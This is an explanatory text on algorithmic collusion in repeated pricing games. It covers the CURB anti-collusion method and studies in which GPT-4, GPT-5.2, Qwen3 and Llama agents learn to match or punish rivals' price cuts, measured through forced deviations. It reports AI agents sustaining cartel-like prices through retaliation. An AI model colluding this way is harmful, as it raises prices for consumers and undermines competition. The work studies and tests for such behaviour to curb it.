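Researchers can also study where a response comes from by changing the training and seeing whether the response changes. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* does this with CURB, a two-part method meant to prevent collusion.

One part is a penalty for treating a rival differently after it has charged a low price. The program looks at the last 500 periods and sorts them by whether the rival's previous price was below its recent median. For each of the fifteen prices, it compares how often the agent charged that price in the two groups:

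distance = ½ × the sum of the differences between the two shares

The distance is 0 if the agent priced the same way in both groups and 1 if it never charged the same price in both. CURB subtracts this distance, multiplied by a penalty strength, from the agent's reward. With a strength of 0.2, an agent that always responded to low prices with a different price would lose a fifth of the monopoly profit each period.

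The other part is synthetic experiences. Every 100 periods, CURB adds five invented records to each agent's training data. In these records the agent undercuts and its rival doesn't retaliate, which is meant to teach the agent that undercutting is safe.

In the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues, tabular agents reached a collusion index of 0.88 without CURB, averaged over 20 seeds. With both parts of CURB, the penalty and the synthetic experiences, at a strength of 0.2, the average fell to 0.003. The penalty alone partly reduced collusion, while the synthetic experiences alone left it close to its original level.

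The forced-deviation test compared ordinary agents with agents trained under the penalty alone, at a strength of 0.5. After a forced price cut, both ordinary agents' prices fell and then recovered, as usual. Under the penalty, the deviator's price dipped but the rival kept its price. The missing retaliation is therefore an effect of the penalty, and the test provides no evidence about the synthetic experiences.

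The test also does not show what the original response was, because the penalty applies to almost any tendency to charge less after the rival has charged less. The penalty would remove a learned punishment, but also a low price left over from early training or a price cut that earns the most in the current period. The test does show that training can change these responses. An entry in a table changes only when the agent uses it, so this is some evidence that the agents visit the relevant states, although the two groups may have settled at different prices.

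If retaliation alone had kept prices high, removing it should have brought them down to the competitive level, but they fell only part of the way. The comparison isn't exact, because the paper reports the effect of the penalty alone on collusion at a strength of 0.2 and its effect on retaliation at 0.5.

The synthetic experiences may have failed when used alone because each one covers a single period. Both firms set their prices at the same time, so a rival can never retaliate in the same period as the cut. If the synthetic experience leads to the state that normally follows a cut, the agent's estimate for that state already includes the retaliation to come. The agent then learns nothing from it that it wouldn't have learned from a real price cut.

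CURB also reduced collusion among DQN agents, but the paper doesn't report forcing a deviation on them, so it is unknown whether their retaliation changed. A better experiment for networks would, late in training, make the rival hold its price for several periods after each cut, then freeze both agents and test them. If the rival's response faded only in agents with this experience, the response would depend on what agents learn from deviations. Researchers have tried the opposite with language models by forcing retaliation into their training.

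## Retaliation in language models trained on pricing games

A language model may respond to a price cut before any training in a pricing game, because it has learned about price wars from text. Its response may therefore come from that earlier training, from numbers in its prompt, or from experience in the game.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents play the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues. They inferred punishment from the agents' own price changes, without forcing a deviation. On average, an agent lowered its price after its rival did, and the effect faded over several periods. They also reset completed runs to an early period and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more. A stated concern about retaliation can therefore keep an agent's price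 up, but the reset experiment doesn't show that its rival would retaliate.

To test the retaliation itself, Tran and Yu trained small language models against different partners, then forced price cuts on them. Because they chose the partners, they knew what kinds of price cuts each model had faced in training.

### Two copies of the same market

A language model's output is partly random, so two runs of the same market can produce different prices even if no agent deviates. To remove most of this noise, Tran and Yu copy a running market together with its price history, the agents' notes and the seeds that fix all later random draws. In one copy they replace one agent's price for a single period, and then both copies continue. Suppose both agents charge 1.81 and the researchers force one down to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period, but 1.81 in the undisturbed copy, its response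 is 1 per unit of the cut.

They checked the method by comparing two copies without any deviation. When they ran the model on their own machines, the rival made the same choice in both copies 94 to 98 per cent of the time. Through OpenAI's service, where reusing a seed only approximately reproduces the output, the figure was 23 to 45 per cent. The average difference between the copies was close to zero in both cases, so the mismatches add noise to the results but no visible bias.

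A response suggests punishment only if it exceeds the current-profit baseline of 0.29 to 0.44 per unit. Tran and Yu also ran comparison agents that cared only about the current period and so had no reason to punish. In a regression on undisturbed play, the price of one of these agents, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, still followed its rival's past price with a coefficient of 0.21, about twice the figure for GPT-4, so such a regression can mislead.

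The researchers also checked that the test could detect punishment by telling agents based on Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with one period at the competitive price. The rival responded by 1.72 per unit of the cut, and the cut lost money. The test was less successful in a trading game where agents saw only total order volume. Agents told to punish large orders often reacted to random trading and showed no significant response to a real deviation. The test can miss punishment if the rival can't reliably see the deviation.

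### Three training partners

Most of the training experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. In each period it read a description of the market and the results of the last eight periods, then named a price. The training method, GRPO, ran groups of eight sessions with the same random events and made choices more likely if they earned more than the group's average. Later profits also counted, with a discount factor of 0.9, so an agent could in principle learn that punishing a rival raises later profits.

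Before training, the model charged more than 7 on average, far above the monopoly price of 1.92, and ignored its rival. Tran and Yu then trained it against three kinds of partner:

- **Itself.** Both firms used the model in training.
- **Tit-for-tat.** A script charged whatever the agent had charged in the previous period.
- **A cheater.** A script charged the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cut it by 10 to 25 per cent about half the time. The agent could stop the cheating for ten periods by starting a price war, which meant charging at least 0.1 less than both the competitive price and the cheater's price.

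For each training partner, the table shows how the agent from the first training run behaved when it played a copy of itself. Profits and gains are in units of one period's competitive profit, and the gain covers nine periods.

| Training partner | Usual price | Profit per period | Response per unit of a 10% cut | Deviator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
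| Cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The agent trained against itself learned to set its price 0.50 above its cost. When the researchers multiplied all prices and costs by ten, it still added 0.50, although the competitive markup was 4.73. The forced price cut lost money even without a response from the rival, because the price was already close to the competitive level.

An agent trained against a tit-for-tat partner learned that undercutting was unprofitable, because the partner matched every cut one period later, so it kept its price high. When two copies of the agent played each other, neither punished the other's cuts, so cutting was profitable. Tran and Yu describe such agents as deterred, and found the same result in all three training runs.

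The agent trained against the cheater learned to copy its rival's last price, so when two copies of it played each other, each matched the other's price cuts in full. In ordinary play, the two copies were almost indistinguishable from the deterred pair, because both pairs charged 2.00 in nearly every period. A regression on past prices would therefore have had almost no variation to fit.

The difference comes from what the agents encountered in training. Tit-for-tat never cuts its price first, so the agent trained against it never had to respond to a cut. The researchers describe that agent's lack of response as untrained behaviour in a state it never visited. Failure to punish a price cut can therefore be just as incidental as apparent punishment.

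The scripted cheater cut its price about 40,000 times in each run. Matching these cuts was profitable because the cheater often returned to the monopoly price in the next period, which left the agent that had copied the cut as the cheaper seller. The profit did not come from deterring further cuts. The script punished unprovoked undercutting with a period at the competitive price, but it didn't punish a matched cut. The agent had learned to undercut a cheater, and the same rule worked as retaliation when it played against a copy of itself.

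### How well matching deters

Tran and Yu trained nine agents against the cheater, each with a different random seed. In seven runs, the copies held their price at 2.00 and matched cuts in full. A 10 per cent cut lost money in four of those runs and was profitable in the other three. In the remaining two runs, the copies often ended up selling at or below cost. Enforcement therefore succeeded in four of the nine runs, but with so few runs the 95 per cent interval for the success rate is wide, from 14 to 79 per cent.

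Whether a price cut is profitable also depends on its size. The cut that would earn the most in a single period, about 16 per cent, lost money overall in all seven pairs. In the runs where the researchers tried smaller cuts, a 2 per cent cut was profitable even though the rival matched it. The copies charge more than the monopoly price, so a small matched cut brings both closer to the price that earns them the most together.

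To compare agents that had settled at different prices, the researchers held both firms at 2.00 for eight periods, which filled the whole price history in the prompt. They then forced one firm to cut its price by 10 per cent. The agents trained against the cheater generally matched the cut in full, whereas those trained against tit-for-tat or themselves didn't respond. An agent trained against the cheater but rewarded only for current profit lowered its price by just 0.11 for each unit of the other firm's cut, so high prices alone don't trigger the matching.

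After this reset, the cut was profitable in all but one of the tested Qwen3 pairs that had trained against the cheater without forced price wars. However, this result depends heavily on the length of the test, because the deterrence is close to break-even. When each firm copies the other's last price, they take turns charging the low price. The deviator gains 0.395 whenever it is the cheaper firm and loses 0.434 whenever its rival is. At a discount factor of 0.95, this adds up to a loss of 0.18 if it continues forever. But the test covers nine periods, and the deviator is cheaper in five of them, so it shows a gain of 0.20. With a tenth period, the result would be a loss of about 0.07.

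Tran and Yu also paired an agent trained against the cheater with one trained against tit-for-tat. Both charged 2.00. The cheater-trained agent matched its partner's price cut, and the cut lost money, but the partner did not respond when the cheater-trained agent cut its own price, and that cut was profitable. The matching rule therefore belongs to the individual agent and works with a partner it never trained with, whereas Q-learning agents lose their coordination when researchers rematch them.

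The researchers then trained the first of the nine agents against itself for another 50 rounds of updates. Its copies almost always charged 2.00, so the eight sessions in each group earned the same and provided no training signal. The agent still matched a price cut immediately, but the copies passed the low price back and forth for less time. A 10 per cent cut became slightly profitable, so matching no longer deterred it.

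### Copying a number or answering a cut

Language models tend to reuse numbers from their prompts, which include the rival's last price. To test how strong this tendency is, Tran and Yu added a reference price of 1.34 to every prompt. That price is low enough to count as a price war in response to any of the cheater's cuts.

The untrained Qwen3-0.6B opened at exactly 1.34 in about half of its sessions. Sixteen of the nineteen trained versions did so in at least 97 per cent of theirs, although none had opened at that price without the line. Twelve of them charged it in at least 90 per cent of all periods. These low prices were not retaliation, because no rival had provoked them, but an evaluator who saw only the prices might have mistaken them for a price war.

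Copying numbers from the prompt doesn't fully explain the matching, though. The agents trained against tit-for-tat charged the reference price in every period and ignored a rival's price cut, even though both prices appeared in their prompt. Training against the cheater seems to have taught agents to copy the rival's last price in particular. These agents also copied price increases in the two runs where the researchers tested this, so they weren't responding only to cheating.

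The habit of copying may also explain why the agents learned to match the cheater but not to start a price war, since the prompt contained the matching price but not the price needed for a war. Holding the monopoly price and answering each cheat with a war would have earned about 5 per cent more than matching, but the nine agents tried a war only 5 to 23 times each in their roughly 40,000 answers.

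An agent trained with the reference price in its prompt from the start undercut the cheater immediately. The cheater cheated only from the monopoly price, so it soon stopped cheating, and the agent settled near the competitive price. The agent had charged the war price without learning to use it in response to cheating.

Other methods gave similar results unless the agents explored much more. Three agents trained with PPO also learned to match and rarely tried a price war. Q-learning agents, which try every price on their grid, learned to wage the war in 49 of 50 runs when given about 30 times as much experience as the language models, but in only one of 50 with roughly the same experience. Untrained Qwen3 models rarely chose the war even at larger sizes; four models with up to 32 billion parameters did so twice in 31,543 answers. The researchers trained only models of up to 4 billion parameters,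 so larger ones might still learn differently.

### Price wars forced into training

The most direct test of whether a response is learned and kept comes from Tran and Yu, who inserted price wars into the training. After one in ten cheats, they replaced the agent's answer with a war price and updated the model as if it had chosen that price. They then counted how often the agent started a war on its own.

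| What the researchers forced | Share of the agent's own answers to a cheat that were wars, late in training |
|---|---|
| Nothing (nine runs) | 0% |
| Wars after a cheat (four runs) | 30–58% |
| Wars after a cheat, left out of the updates (one run) | 0% |
| The war price when nobody had cheated (one run) | 2% |
| Random prices after a cheat (three runs) | 0%, 20% and 40% |

The third and fourth rows help show that the agents in the second row learned to respond to cheating. An agent didn't learn the price wars just by playing through them; the updates also had to give it credit for them. In the fourth row, where the agent was rewarded for the low price at other times, it learned to charge that price unprovoked but seldom used it to answer a cheat. When the agents were rewarded only for current profit, the forced wars had no effect.

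The researchers then tested under which conditions this response appeared. They paired each of the four agents with its own copy, held both at the same price, and forced one to cut its price by 20 per cent. The starting price was either the monopoly price, from which the cheater had cut in training, or 2.00, where the copies usually settled. The cut came either in period 3 or in period 51, which was beyond the 16 periods of a training session. The prompt showed the period number.

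| Training run | Monopoly price, period 3 | Monopoly price, period 51 | 2.00, period 3 | 2.00, period 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | War | War | Match | Match |
| Second | War | War | War | War |
| Third | War | Match | War | Match |
| Fourth | War | Weaker war | Match | Match |

All four agents started a price war when both the price and the period resembled their training. The second also did so in every other state, while the first and fourth did so only at the monopoly price and the third only in early periods. In training, the cheater never charged 2.00 and no session reached period 51, so this is close to a test on states withheld from training.

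A price war in the first column is a retained strategy, because the agents learned it in similar states and still had it when training ended. The second agent's price war at 2.00 in period 51 is a generalization from that strategy. Four agents with the same kind of training generalized in three different ways, so knowing what an agent had learned wasn't enough to predict what it would do in other states.

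An ordinary forced deviation would have missed the price war in three of the four agents, because it would have started from their usual price of 2.00 late in a session. At that point they only matched a cut, and a 10 per cent cut was profitable. The second agent's copies instead answered it with a larger cut, and the deviator lost more than two periods' worth of competitive profit. A weak response in settled play therefore doesn't show that an agent never learned to punish.

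Agents that learn to fight price wars don't necessarily keep prices high. Two Llama-3.2-1B models also learned the forced war, but their copies' prices drifted down to roughly the competitive level or below. In one Qwen3-0.6B run with only three forced wars per hundred cheats, the copies undercut each other until the price reached zero in 38 of 40 sessions. The larger Qwen3-4B learned the war in all three runs, but only one pair of copies used it against a 10 per cent cut from their usual price.

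### A written rule for matching cuts

Tran and Yu also tested models that had not trained in the game, using the prompts of Fish and colleagues. These agents keep written plans from one period to the next, so a researcher can read, restore or change some of their strategy.

GPT-5.2 matched a 10 per cent price cut almost exactly, with a response of 1.01 per unit of the cut. When the prompt told it to care only about current profit, the response fell to 0.45, close to what an agent with that goal should do. In the original version, 9 of 16 final plans contained a rule for matching a lower price, but only two of the eight pairs settled at cartel-like prices, so the rule didn't reliably lead to collusion.

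The researchers rebuilt the final state of one of those two pairs, which had been charging about 1.81. They kept the prices, history and written plans, and changed only the goal in the prompt. With the original goal, the rival matched the price cut in full. With the goal of maximising current profit, it lowered its price by only 0.40 per unit of the cut, even though its plan still included the rule to match. The written rule alone therefore didn't produce the matching. The test with the changed goal used only four deviations, all in one session that the researchers had chosen for its high price.

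The deviator lost about the same amount under both goals because its own later prices also changed. The loss alone couldn't show whether the rival was punishing it, so the researchers relied on the size of the rival's response.

Other models' written comments about retaliation did not reliably predict their behaviour. Open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses, but none punished a forced price cut unless the researchers had told it to.

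### Enforcement without an intention to punish

Tran and Yu's definition does not depend on the rule behind a response, so even an agent that simply copies its rival's price can count as enforcing a cartel. This could happen when competing firms use copies of the same model, which learned to match price cuts for an unrelated reason.

Q-learning agents in the pricing game are punishers by the same definition, since their response to a price cut makes the cut unprofitable. Tran and Yu found that these agents also cut their prices after a rival raises its price, by 1.26 per unit, consistent with an earlier finding by Epivent and Lambin. They conclude that the agents respond to any departure from their usual prices, but the agents still count as punishers.

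Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reach the opposite verdict because they also ask whether the most profitable longer deviation would pay.

The choice of standard matters for the language models too. If two agents both charge 2.00 and one copies the other's price, the other could cut to the monopoly price of 1.92 and stay there. It would earn more in the first period, and still slightly more than at 2.00 once its rival had matched the cut. Tran and Yu acknowledge that such pairs are not in equilibrium. Their test forces a deviation for only one period, so it doesn't measure the profit from a lasting cut, and it could also miss an agent that punishes only repeated cheating.
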